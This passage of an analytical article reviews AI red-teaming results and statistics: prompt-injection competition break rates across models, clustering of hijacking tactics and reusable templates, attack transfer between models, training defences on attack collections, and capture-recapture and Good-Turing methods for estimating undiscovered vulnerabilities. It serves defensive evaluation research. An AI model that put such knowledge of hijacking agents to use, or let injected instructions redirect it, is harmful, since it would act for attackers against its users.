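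Entrants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, which made their task easier than a real attacker's, but they had only one chance to influence the agent in each attempt. They achieved 8,648 breaks in 271,588 attempts, a rate of 3.2%. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which now have successors. The main results cover 37 scenarios, excluding four pilots. Entrants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 but Opus 4.5 in only 13. The 50 most active entrants accounted for about 88% of the activity.

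Dziemian and colleagues removed duplicates only if someone had used the same text against the same model in the same scenario. A person who pasted one text into all 13 models could still score 13 breaks. If each combination of model and scenario counts as one finding, there can be at most 533 findings (13 models × 41 scenarios), so at least 94% of the breaks were repeats.

To identify tactics, the researchers had a language model tag each attack with up to eight strategies, which produced more than 150,000 descriptions. They used embeddings to group these into nearly 1,000 clusters, had models summarise and shorten the resulting list, and settled on 27 tactics after checking the list by hand. They then applied these labels to all the attempts.

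Attempts used about four of the 27 tactics on average. One tactic, giving the agent a seemingly valid reason to comply, appeared in about half of all attempts, so it's probably too broad to count as one weakness. Success rates by tactic ranged from 1.6% for emotional manipulation to 4.3% for fake reasoning. But each successful attempt counts towards every tactic it used, so these rates can't show which tactic made it work.

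### Who wrote the attacks that worked widely

Dziemian and colleagues also looked for attacks that worked in many scenarios with only small changes. They used a sample of 2,679 successful attacks, with at most nine from each combination of model and scenario. They linked any two attacks whose embeddings had a similarity above 0.8 and treated any group connected by a chain of links as one cluster. Five clusters covered at least three scenarios.

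| Cluster | Attacks | Scenarios | Models | People who wrote them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 21 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 11 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 18 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 19 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

Each of the first four clusters came from one person reusing their own idea. In the fifth, different people wrote nearly the same text, perhaps because they all knew the same published technique. Without the person behind the largest cluster, the organisers might have missed a template that worked in 21 scenarios, but they would have lost almost nothing without any one of the fifth cluster's nine contributors. That is a good reason to invite many people, even though a few did most of the attacking.

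The five clusters contain 117 attacks, about 4% of the sample, but the other 96% weren't necessarily all different. The limit of nine attacks per combination had already removed many repeats. The analysis also left out clusters that covered only one or two scenarios, and it would miss attacks that used the same tactic in different words.

### Attacks that work on other models

Researchers can also look for shared weaknesses by testing whether an attack that broke one model breaks others. Dziemian and colleagues replayed the 2,679 attacks once on each of the 13 models and two more, leaving out the computer-use attacks for models that couldn't read images.

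| Model the attacks had broken | Attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50% | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | At least 12% | 12% to 69% |
| GPT-5 | 163 | 1% to 5% | Over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on weaker models |

Attacks that broke the most robust model usually had a good chance of working on the others, while attacks that broke weak models rarely worked on robust ones. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. If so, a few people skilled enough to break the most robust model might produce findings that matter to every developer.

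The results are weaker evidence for this than they look. The attacks on Opus 4.5 could only come from scenarios in which someone had broken it, and these may have been the easiest scenarios for every model. Comparing attacks from the same scenario would remove this problem. Entrants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model to another, so some of the 44 may have begun as attacks on weaker models. The table groups attacks by the model they broke, not by the attackers' skill, so it can't show that better attackers wrote the ones that transferred.

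The strongest attackers may not find everything. Almost none of the 276 attacks on Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A team that tested its attacks only on Opus 4.5 would have discarded them as failures, even though Qwen's developers would want to know about them.

Attacks can also suit one model without being stronger or weaker overall. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained against nine models in one experiment. Attacks it developed for one model didn't always work on the other eight.

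### Breaks at a steady rate

For every model in the competition, the number of breaks rose in nearly a straight line as people made more attempts. The researchers published no such curve for distinct tactics or templates, and the number of breaks alone doesn't show whether entrants kept discovering new weaknesses at the same rate throughout the competition.

Suppose a model has five equally exploitable weaknesses and 3.2% of attempts succeed. After 1,000 attempts, entrants would have about 32 breaks and would almost certainly have found all five weaknesses. After 10,000, they would have about 320 breaks but still only five weaknesses. A plot of breaks against attempts would be a straight line, even though entrants found nearly all the weaknesses in the first tenth of the competition.

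Some of the competition's curves steepened for a while, in two cases when people discovered a template that worked widely. A burst of breaks may therefore come from repeated use of one discovery. A slower period could contain more new ideas if entrants were exploring rather than repeating what worked.

### When a larger collection made a worse defence

Repetition also matters if a developer uses successful attacks as training data. Zorz reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (November 2026) that AI agents retrained on a larger collection of attacks were easier to hijack. The report is based on *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which compared two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith.

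Both programs attacked the same two small models in 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded in 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded in 33% and collected 4,282. He and colleagues retrained separate copies of each model on each collection, using either reinforcement learning or imitation, in which the model learns to act as it would have without the attack. They tested each copy in 40 new tasks with three unfamiliar kinds of attack. The table gives the number of tasks in which the most successful kind hijacked the agent. The last column is for a third attacker, which He and colleagues designed to find more varied attacks.

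| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection led to a weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but only one gap is large, at 19 tasks against 11. The other gaps are one or two tasks. Even the large gap would appear by chance about one time in ten if the two collections were equally good and each copy had faced its own random sample of 40 tasks. The 40 tasks were also ones where simple attacks had already succeeded against the original Qwen3-4B.

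All the agents in the table had some training against attacks, so the result doesn't mean that training made them easier to hijack than no training. A more direct example comes from an earlier study that Damianakis and Psounis cite, in which adding attacks based on just two templates to the training data raised the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%.

He and colleagues suspected that PISmith had mostly reused a few tactics, as automated attackers often do when they are rewarded for success. To test this, they had a language model explain how each successful attack redirected the agent. They then looked for 32 recurring components that could roughly reproduce any of the explanations as a weighted mix of a few. A second model rated, from 0 to 1, how completely these components explained attacks from another source. If a program keeps finding new tactics, this score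 should rise as its collection of attacks grows.

RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama 8B. PISmith's stopped improving early and sometimes fell, which is odd because the larger collection contained every attack in the smaller one. He and colleagues suggest that common tactics crowded rare ones out of the 32 components. If so, the score depends partly on how often tactics repeat, as well as on how many there are. The score doesn't count copies, so it can't show how many of the 7,132 attacks were the same. The researchers didn't check the second model's ratings against human judgement.

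Their own program, PIPETTE, gives the attacker an extra reward for each success, and the reward is larger when known components explain the attack poorly. With this reward, the program's collection reached scores of about 0.60 and 0.77. It was also the largest of the three collections, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, and the agents trained on it were the hardest to hijack in all four comparisons. A large collection therefore isn't harmful in itself. Variety is a plausible reason this one worked better, but the three programs also sampled attacks differently, which could also explain the result.

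The imitation results also need some caution, because an agent that does less of what its user asks may also do less of what an attacker asks. Llama 8B completed 40% of ordinary tasks before training, but only 15% or 16% after learning by imitation from either of the two older programs' attacks.

### Do people and programs find the same things?

Damianakis and Psounis compared the successes of four automated attackers, including their own program, AutoPI, using the same rule for each. All four attacked Qwen3.6-35B in the same set of simulated tasks, except that AutoDojo skipped the hardest part. Claude read each successful text three times without knowing which program wrote it, and a technique counted if at least two readings agreed. The table shows how many groups each program reached at three levels of detail.

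| Program | 6 classes | 34 techniques | 132 sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI | 6 | 31 | 78 |
| PIMiner | 6 | 22 | 48 |
| Climbing the Hill | 6 | 21 | 38 |
| AutoDojo | 5 | 21 | 38 |

The first three programs found the same classes of attack. AutoPI found twice as many sub-techniques as Climbing the Hill, although Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many tasks. At the level between classes and sub-techniques, 25 techniques worked both for AutoPI and for at least one of the other three. Another six worked only for AutoPI, and another three worked only for the others.

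AutoPI had an advantage in this comparison because it writes an attack for every sub-technique in PIAtlas, which AutoPI's developers created. The number of breaks also affected the gap, which was much smaller when Damianakis and Psounis compared 98 breaks from each program. In that comparison, AutoPI averaged 22.9 techniques and PIMiner 20.4.

Small samples can also make attackers look more different than they are. Suppose two identical attackers each produce ten breaks at random from 20 equally likely classes. Each finds about eight classes, but only about three are found by both, which is 25% of the classes they find between them. With 100 breaks each, this overlap rises to 99%.

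Comparisons of human and automated attackers usually cover only success rates. Wallace and colleagues had OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, attack GPT-5.1 in the scenarios from Gray Swan's competition, and it succeeded much more often than people had. The researchers didn't measure how many of GPT-Red's methods people had also used, and they acknowledge that people may find kinds of attack that it would not.

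OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to help train GPT-5.6. It tested the new model by replaying human attacks from the competition that it had kept out of training, and none worked. GPT-Red still succeeded just under 4% of the time. One round of training apparently stopped everything in the human collection, so under the "one fix" rule all those attacks would count as a single weakness. But GPT-Red could adapt its attacks to GPT-5.6, while the human attackers had no chance to adapt theirs and might have found new ones that worked.

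Anthropic's comparison of strategies appears to be the only published attempt to measure the overlap between human and automated findings on the same targets. The two samples shared 56% of the strategies, though the true overlap could be higher, as it was for the two identical attackers.

A better study would take equal numbers of breaks from people and programs and have someone group them without knowing which came from which. It would also randomly split the human breaks in half and measure how much the halves overlap. If the breaks from people and programs overlapped clearly less than two equally large samples of human breaks did, the difference would be hard to explain by small sample size.

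## Can the number of undiscovered vulnerabilities be estimated?

Researchers can also use the overlap between two attackers' findings to estimate how much both of them missed. Ecologists developed the method, called capture-recapture, to count animals they can't see all at once. They catch some animals, mark them and let them go. After the animals have had time to mix, they catch a second group and check what fraction are marked. That fraction is an estimate of how much of the population the first catch included, so a low fraction suggests that it missed many animals.

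Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, explain the simplest version, the Lincoln-Petersen estimator. It assumes that the marked share of the second catch is the same as the marked share of the whole population:

estimated total = (size of first catch × size of second catch) / number caught both times

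In red teaming, vulnerability classes take the place of animals. Suppose one team finds 40 classes, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's classes. If it also found half of all the classes that exist, the total is 60 (40 × 30 / 20). Together the teams have found 50 classes, so about ten remain.

### What the calculation assumes

The set of vulnerabilities has to stay the same while both teams search. Suppose the developer fixes ten of the 20 shared classes before the second team starts. That team then finds only 20 classes, ten of them shared, and the estimate rises to 80 (40 × 20 / 10), although the system now has fewer vulnerabilities.

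The estimate also depends on matching the two lists correctly. If the person comparing them overlooks five of the 20 matches, the estimate rises to 80 and 25 classes seem to be missing. If they wrongly merge five more pairs, it falls to 48 and only three seem to be missing. The estimate is sensitive to these errors because the number of matches is small.

The teams must also work independently. If the second team only repeats the first team's work, both lists contain the same 40 classes, so the estimate is 40 and nothing seems to be missing.

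Finally, at least one of the teams must be equally likely to find every class. This is probably the hardest condition to meet. Suppose a system has 50 easy classes, which each team has an 80% chance of finding, and 50 hard ones, which each team has a 5% chance of finding. On average, each team finds 42.5 classes, and about 32.1 of them are shared. The estimate is about 56 classes (42.5 × 42.5 / 32.1), but the system has 100. The teams have found about 53 classes between them, so they would think they had missed about three when they had missed about 47.

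The large overlap between the teams' findings comes from the easy classes of vulnerability, and the teams mistake it for evidence that they have found nearly everything. Shared methods have the same effect even if no class is inherently harder to find. If both teams learned from the same guide, they will both find the classes it covers easily and have trouble finding the rest.

If two teams have opposite specialities, the estimate is too high. Suppose one team has an 80% chance of finding each of 50 technical classes and a 10% chance of finding each of 50 cultural ones, while the other team has the reverse. On average, each team finds 45 classes and they share eight, which gives an estimate of about 253 classes when there are 100. Together they have found 82. In the earlier probability model, the estimate is too high when the covariance is negative, as it is here, and too low when it is positive.

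The expert and the novice from that model show how much the estimate depends on which teams are compared. The system had ten vulnerabilities, four of which no expert could find. Two experts would each find 4.8 on average, with 3.84 found by both, which gives an estimate of six. That is the number of vulnerabilities experts can find. An expert and the novice would have 1.44 in common, which gives an estimate of ten. This matches the true total because the novice was equally likely to find any of the ten.

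### What can be learned from the rarest finds

Capture-recapture needs at least two searches of the same system. Other methods need only one log, provided it records how often each class came up. Let *n* be the number of breaks in the log, *f1* the number of classes seen exactly once, and *f2* the number seen exactly twice. Ecologists call the classes seen once singletons. The Good-Turing estimate is:

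chance that the next break belongs to a new class ≈ *f1* / *n*

*Besting Good–Turing* (Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to a 1953 paper in which I. J. Good reported on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. If a break is the only one of its class in the log, it would have been new even if it had come last. Any other break would have repeated a class already found. The log has *f1* of these singletons among its *n* breaks, so *f1* / *n* is the share of breaks that would have been new if they had come last.

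In 1984 the statistician Anne Chao proposed a lower bound on the number of classes:

total classes ≥ classes seen + *f1*² / (2 × *f2*)

If every rare class turns up λ times on average in a log of this length, the numbers of rare classes seen zero times, once and twice will be roughly in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. Dividing 2 × *f2* by *f1* then gives λ, and dividing *f1* by λ gives the number of unseen classes. If some rare classes are much rarer than others, more will be unseen than this calculation implies, so the result is a lower bound.

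Suppose a red team has found 200 breaks in 50 classes, with eight classes seen once and four seen twice. The chance that the next break belongs to a new class is about 8/200, or 4%. Chao's lower bound on the total number of classes is 50 + 8²/(2 × 4) = 58, so at least eight remain undiscovered. Both figures are rough because they depend on the few classes seen only once or twice. The true chance of finding a new class could easily be 2% or 8%.

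### How many are left, or how likely is the next one?

A 4% chance that the next break belongs to a new class is consistent with eight missing classes or with many more. If there are eight, each accounts for about 0.5% of breaks on average. But 800 classes that each account for 0.005% of breaks would also produce about eight singletons in 200 breaks. The chance that the next break is new would still be about 4%, and almost 800 classes would be undiscovered. Chao therefore thought it unreasonable to estimate a total and offered a minimum instead.

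Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, argue that a developer deciding whether to release software should care more about the chance that a user will encounter an undiscovered fault than about the number of such faults. Ten faults in an obscure menu affect fewer users than one fault on the sign-in screen. They propose *f1* / *n* as a cautious estimate of the share of users who will encounter a fault that testing missed.

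The estimate is cautious only on average. In one of the simulations, with 20 equally common faults and 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 29.3%, slightly above the true average of 27.7%. But it fell below the true value in 47% of samples, so a developer who treated a single estimate as an upper bound would have been wrong almost half the time.

A low chance of encountering a new fault is also less reassuring when attackers are looking for one. Suppose 3% of attempts succeed and 4% of successes belong to new classes. About one attempt in 830 would then reveal a new class, so a program making 10,000 attempts would have about 12 such successes. An attacker who avoids known methods might need far fewer attempts.

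### The record in software inspection

*Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) reports that researchers introduced the method to software inspection in 1992. In an inspection, several people separately read the same document or code and list the faults they find. Each reader acts as one round of trapping, and a fault that two readers list counts as recaptured.

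Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on real inspections of requirements documents, which describe what a piece of software should do. Some versions assume that all faults are equally easy to find, while others allow faults, readers or both to vary. The researchers knew how many faults each document contained, so they could tell that the estimates tended to be too low. With fewer than four readers, no version was accurate enough, and some estimates were far too low.

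They recommended a jackknife estimator, which allows for some faults being harder to find than others. Its simplest form adds roughly the number of singletons to the number of classes seen. For the log of 200 breaks, this again gives 58. A second version adds twice the number of singletons and subtracts the number of classes seen twice, which gives 62. Ahrefors and colleagues report that most evaluations up to 2004 also recommended a jackknife, but that the method still needed testing in practice.

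If estimates are usually too low, researchers can raise them by the amount that earlier ones fell short. Briand and colleagues tried this and found limitations both in theory and in their data. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, had more success with a correction that filtered the data and used a factor based on experience. A red team would find it hard to calculate such a factor because it rarely learns how many vulnerabilities an earlier system had.

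A simple alternative to the statistical methods is to ask testers how much they think they missed. Briand and colleagues mention a study in which inspectors estimated what share of the faults they had found, and the median error was zero. Individual estimates could still have been far off, but the result suggests that a red team should at least ask its members for their estimates.

### A day and a week of fuzzing

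A fuzzer tests software by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the ecologists' methods to fuzzing by treating each input as an animal and each path it takes through the code as a species. The table gives Böhme's counts from a week-long test of a program that reads image files, with totals calculated from Chao's formula.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
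|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths found | 4,944 | About 5,100 |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated total number of paths | About 6,370 | About 5,200 |

After a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total was 5,408. The 12-hour estimate was therefore probably about 1,000 too high, and the 24-hour estimate was too low, since the fuzzer had already found more paths than that. The counts would still have helped someone decide when to stop, because the expected wait for a new path rose from about a minute and a half to 15 minutes during the first day.

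Böhme then ran ten 100-hour tests on each of six programs. Nobody knew the true totals, so Böhme used the estimates at 100 hours in their place. For four of the programs, the average estimate came within 10% of that figure in the first 12 hours, and for the other two it took 48 hours. This measures how soon the estimates settled, which is not quite the same as whether they were right. For one program, the average results at 48 hours implied a total of about 9,900 paths. When Böhme let those tests run for 800 hours, they found 10,846 on average.

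In *Reachable Coverage*, Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) call such an estimate a "false peak", after the point on a mountain that climbers mistake for the summit. They compared seven estimators on six widely used programs, running at least 30 week-long tests of each program. The species here were basic blocks, short stretches of code that always run from start to finish. The table compares the average estimates after one day with what the fuzzer had reached by the end of the week.

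| Program | Blocks reached in a day | Estimated total, seven methods | Blocks reached in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| ffmpeg | 15,296 | 15,362 to 17,237 | 22,555 |
| freetype2 | 6,294 | 6,439 to 7,068 | 7,204 |
| gif2png | 486 | 486 | 506 |
| jasper | 3,959 | 4,004 to 4,517 | 4,584 |
| jsoncpp | 1,113 | 1,113 | 1,124 |
| readelf | 2,716 | 2,782 to 3,105 | 3,056 |

For five of the six programs, the fuzzer found more within the week than any of the seven methods had estimated. For gif2png and jsoncpp, all seven methods estimated after a day that nothing was left to find, but the fuzzer then found more. Using several estimators does little to prevent such underestimates, because they all rely on the same rare finds.

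The methods did better on five small programs whose code the fuzzer could explore completely. Early estimates were often too low, but most methods later came within about 15% of the true total on average and then improved further. The jackknife estimators were the most accurate, as they had been in software inspection.

### Why the estimates stop too soon

The false peaks may occur because modern fuzzers adapt as they run. When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps that input and makes variations of it, so the fuzzer gets better at reaching code that was once almost out of reach. The formulas assume that the chance of reaching any given piece of code stays fixed.

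Liyanage and colleagues removed the learning by simulating searches with fixed chances taken from the week-long tests. Early estimates were still poor, so learning can't be the whole explanation. When a system has many very rare classes, a short log may contain almost no information about them. The estimates became informative only once the search was within about a factor of ten of the length needed to find everything. Close to that point, most were accurate to within 3%.

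*Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to separate the two causes by running the same fuzzers with and without learning. The plan also includes a test of a proposed rule that estimates become reliable once singletons no longer outnumber classes seen twice. The log of 200 breaks has eight singletons and four classes seen twice, so it would not yet meet that rule.

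Describing more accurately how often classes occur doesn't necessarily improve the estimate. In *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing* (2026), Attanayake and colleagues fitted six distributions to data from seven programs. The best-fitting distribution gave estimates of reachable coverage no more accurate than those from methods that assume no distribution.

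The chance that the next test will find a new vulnerability is easier to estimate than the total number of vulnerabilities, but learning from earlier tests distorts that estimate too. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that standard methods substantially underestimate the risk when a fuzzer learns. An engineer who stops once the estimate reaches an acceptable level might need to test for orders of magnitude longer to bring the actual risk down to that level.

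Good-Turing can also overstate the chance of a new find when finds come in groups. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe a program in which one unusual input reaches about 1,000 new pieces of code at once. After 100 inputs there are 1,021 singletons, so *f1* / *n* is 10.21, which can't be a probability. They instead count the inputs that contain at least one singleton. There are three, so the estimated chance is 3%. On eight real programs, the median error of their method was one-fifth that of Good-Turing.

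### Do these methods suit a red team?

To use any of these methods, a red team has to record repeat discoveries of the same vulnerability class, even though they may be a waste of an attacker's time. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas warn against using public lists of bugs, because people usually report a bug only once, however many users encounter it. A red-team report that lists each vulnerability class once has the same problem. Every class on the list is a singleton, so *f1* / *n* is 100% whatever the system is like, and the list can't be used for an estimate.

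The organiser then has to decide what to count. In Gray Swan's three-week competition, one person wrote 63 of the sampled attacks from a single template, which worked in 21 scenarios. This template looks common if the organiser counts attacks, but it is a singleton if they count people. Counting people better reflects how easily the competition could have missed it.

When the samples are people, *f1* / *n* estimates how many new classes one more attacker of the same kind would find, which can differ from the chance that they find any. Suppose 100 attackers take part and 12 classes each have only one discoverer. The expected number of new classes is then 0.12. But if just three people discovered all 12, the chance that the next attacker finds anything new is closer to 3%, by Lee and Böhme's method. Both figures would help an organiser decide whether to invite more people.

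Attackers also learn and copy. When a competitor discovers a template that works widely, breaks that used to be rare can suddenly become common, as they do when a fuzzer learns. If other entrants copy the template, a class of vulnerability that only one person discovered may end up with dozens of breaks and look as if many people had found it independently.

An automated attacker can lower the estimate by repeating itself. Suppose it adds 1,000 breaks of one familiar kind to the log of 200. There are still eight singletons, but *n* is now 1,200, so the estimated chance that the next break belongs to a new class drops from 4% to 0.7%. That may be a good estimate for the attacker's own next break, but nobody has learned anything more about the system's other weaknesses.

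Many attackers stop when they succeed, especially when the rules give no points for a second method. If a goal has one easy weakness and one hard one, most people will use only the easy one. Their lists then overlap heavily and leave out the hard weakness, so the estimate of undiscovered vulnerabilities is too low.

Developers may update the system during the search. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas treat each estimate as applying to one version of the system at one point in time, so a red team would have to start a new count after every change. Each estimate would then be based on fewer breaks, and the methods perform worst on small logs.

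The grouping rule may have the largest effect. If the team divides the same 200 breaks more finely, into 80 classes including 40 singletons and ten seen twice, the chance of a new class rises from 4% to 20%, and Chao's bound rises from 58 to 160. A very coarse rule can reduce the estimate of unseen classes to zero. Researchers sorted the 271,588 attempts in Gray Swan's competition into 27 tactics, so every tactic almost certainly appeared many times. With no singletons, the formulas would give an estimate of zero missing tactics, but only because the researchers used a list of 27.

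### A rough estimate from Anthropic's logs

No published study seems to use these estimators on the findings of an AI red team. Researchers usually measure what an exercise found. For example, *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports six measures, including the number of vulnerabilities found per unit of time, their severity and their novelty. Its coverage score counts how many of six threat categories the automated red-teaming program reached. None of the measures estimates how many vulnerabilities the program missed.

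Anthropic's comparison of its automated attacker, Anvil, with the people in its bug bounties allows a rough estimate. People used 48 strategies, Anvil used 36, and 30 appeared in both samples. Capture-recapture gives an estimated total of 57.6 strategies (48 × 36 / 30). Anthropic had already identified 54, so only about four would remain undiscovered.

That number is probably too low. Some strategies are easier for both people and language models to think of, which increases the overlap. Researchers can also give Anvil strategies to start from, so it may not have found all of the shared ones independently. But people and programs may have opposite specialities, which would make the estimate too high. These biases might partly cancel out, but we can't tell from the three counts whether they do.

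Even an unbiased estimate would count only strategies that could appear in logs like these. Anthropic compared samples of the logs, so some of the four missing strategies may be in the parts it didn't sample.

### Blind spots in wearables and hospitals

*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) defines a related measure of how thinly data covers the situations an AI system will meet. Blind-spot mass is the total probability of all situations that have fewer than a chosen number of examples in the data. If that number is one, blind-spot mass is the chance of meeting a situation with no examples, which is what Good-Turing estimates.

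The paper measures blind-spot mass in movement data from wrist-worn sensors and in records of 275 hospital admissions. With a minimum of five examples, it was 94.9% in both. The paper presents this match as evidence that such gaps are a general feature of machine learning.

The match may largely reflect how the researchers divided the data. For this comparison, they divided the movement data especially finely, and the hospital data had a separate category for each four-character diagnosis code. With only 275 admissions spread over so many codes, most were bound to be rare. When they increased the number of categories in other movement data from 14 to 78, blind-spot mass rose even though the data was the same.

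Pal and colleagues also calculated their results from the observed share of each situation. A situation that never appeared has an observed share of zero, so it adds nothing to the total. The 94.9% therefore describes situations with one to four examples and leaves out those with none, which a red team would most want to know about.

The idea could still be useful for planning. A developer could divide real use of a system by language, topic and type of user, then calculate the share that falls into categories where red teamers have made fewer than, say, 50 attempts. This would measure where red teamers have searched, regardless of how many vulnerabilities they found. It would miss attacks that look nothing like ordinary use.

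### Attackers nobody sampled

All these methods estimate what more of the same kind of searching would find. Böhme notes that statistical claims about a fuzzer hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas make a similar point about users. The same formula, *f1* / *n*, predicts what a fuzzer will encounter next or, when applied to a sample of users, what the next user will encounter.

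A red team's log alone cannot show how many vulnerabilities lie outside what the team tried, whatever formula is used. Imagine two systems that behave identically in English. The first has no weaknesses in other languages, while the second has 40 that appear only in Khmer. If everyone on the red team writes in English, both systems are equally likely to produce any given log. A formula that uses only the log must therefore give the same estimate for both, and that estimate will be wrong for at least one of them.

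More data from the same attackers doesn't help, since the results of a million English attempts would be equally likely on either system. Han and colleagues developed a method that outperforms Good-Turing at estimating how common each item in a population is, but it also assumes that the sample comes from that population.

Organisers can correct for some differences between the red team and the real attackers. If the team includes a few Khmer speakers and the real attackers will include many, the organisers can calculate *f1* / *n* separately for each language and weight the results to match the expected mix. They need to know roughly what the mix will be and have enough breaks from each group, so they can't correct for a group with no members on the team.

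Organisers can, however, test whether an estimate applies to a new group. Suppose experienced English-speaking jailbreakers produced the log of 200 breaks, and the organisers then bring in people with different languages and skills. If the 4% estimate applied to the newcomers too, about two of their first 50 breaks would belong to classes missing from the original log. If 15 breaks belong to new classes, the estimate described only the original team. Finding only two would be some evidence that it applies to these newcomers as well, though the next group could still be different.

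## What does it prove when a red team finds nothing?

A red team that finds no breaks has nothing to group or count, so it can't estimate how many vulnerability classes it missed. It can still put a limit on how often the system fails. Suppose testers pick 520 prompts independently and at random from a large collection, and every reply is harmless. If the system failed on a share *p* of the collection, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)^520. That chance is below 5% when *p* exceeds about 0.57%, so the testers can be fairly confident that the true failure rate on the collection is no higher than that.

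There is a shortcut for this calculation:

95% upper limit ≈ 3 / number of tries without a failure

If all 520 tries fail, the rule of three gives an upper 95% confidence limit of 3/520, or 0.58%, on the attack success rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who read about operations with no reported complications. The rule works well for more than 30 tries.

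The limit applies only to prompts picked from the same collection in the same way, and an attacker doesn't pick at random. If one prompt in a million always works, 520 random prompts will miss it 99.95% of the time, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

The tries also have to be independent, but many test prompts are variations on a few templates. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts count as only about 274 independent ones, and the limit rises to roughly 1.1%.

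### Would an unsafe system have passed too?

Kaur's main argument is that a clean result is evidence of safety only if an unsafe system would have been less likely to produce it. The likelihood ratio measures this:

likelihood ratio = chance of the result if the system is unsafe / chance of the result if it is safe

A clean result is strong evidence of safety when the ratio is close to 0 and no evidence either way when it is 1. Suppose an unsafe system gives harmful replies to 0.1% of prompts and an acceptably safe one to 0.05%. The unsafe system has a 59% chance of passing all 520 prompts and the safe one has a 77% chance, so the ratio of the first to the second is 0.77. If safe and unsafe seemed equally likely beforehand, a clean result should lower the estimated chance that the system is unsafe from 50% to 44%.

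The table repeats the calculation for other harm rates, always assuming that the safe system fails half as often as the unsafe one.

| Harm rate of the unsafe system | Chance it is unsafe after 520 clean prompts (50% before) | Clean prompts needed to halve the odds | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 138 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 44% | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 49% | 13,862 | 46,049 |
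| 0.001% | 49.9% | 138,629 | 460,514 |

A few hundred prompts are therefore quite informative about common failures but nearly useless for rare ones. In the first row, even one harmful reply in 520 would be evidence that the system is the safe one, because the unsafe one would have produced about five.

These numbers depend heavily on which two systems are compared. A system that fails 0.1% of the time is hard to tell from one that fails half as often. But if the unsafe system failed 1% of the time and the safe one 0.05%, the same 520 prompts without a failure would give a likelihood ratio of 0.007, which is strong evidence that the system is the safe one. A developer who quotes a likelihood ratio needs to state both failure rates.

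The conclusion also depends on what people believed beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that anyone estimating the chance of something that hasn't happened yet should use all the information they have, even if a more cautious assumption seems safer. With a ratio of 0.77, someone who thought there was a 10% chance the system was unsafe should lower that to 8%, and someone who started at 90% should lower it to 87%.

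The amount of evidence needed depends on how much worse it would be to release an unsafe system than to delay a safe one. If the release would be 100 times as bad, and the system is initially as likely to be unsafe as safe, Kaur calculates that the evidence must cut the odds that it is unsafe a hundredfold. That takes 915 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

### When a skilled team fails

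Kaur applies the same reasoning to red teams by treating a whole campaign as one try. If a team that would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or one-ninth. Kaur measures evidence in bits, where each bit halves the odds that the system is unsafe, so the failed campaign provides log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. About 4,400 clean prompts would provide as much evidence that a system's harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

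The 90% and 10% are illustrative figures, not measurements of any real red team. The first two rows below use Kaur's numbers, and the third adds an invented team of beginners.

| Team | Success against unsafe systems | Success against safe systems | Evidence if it finds nothing | Chance the system is unsafe (50% before) |
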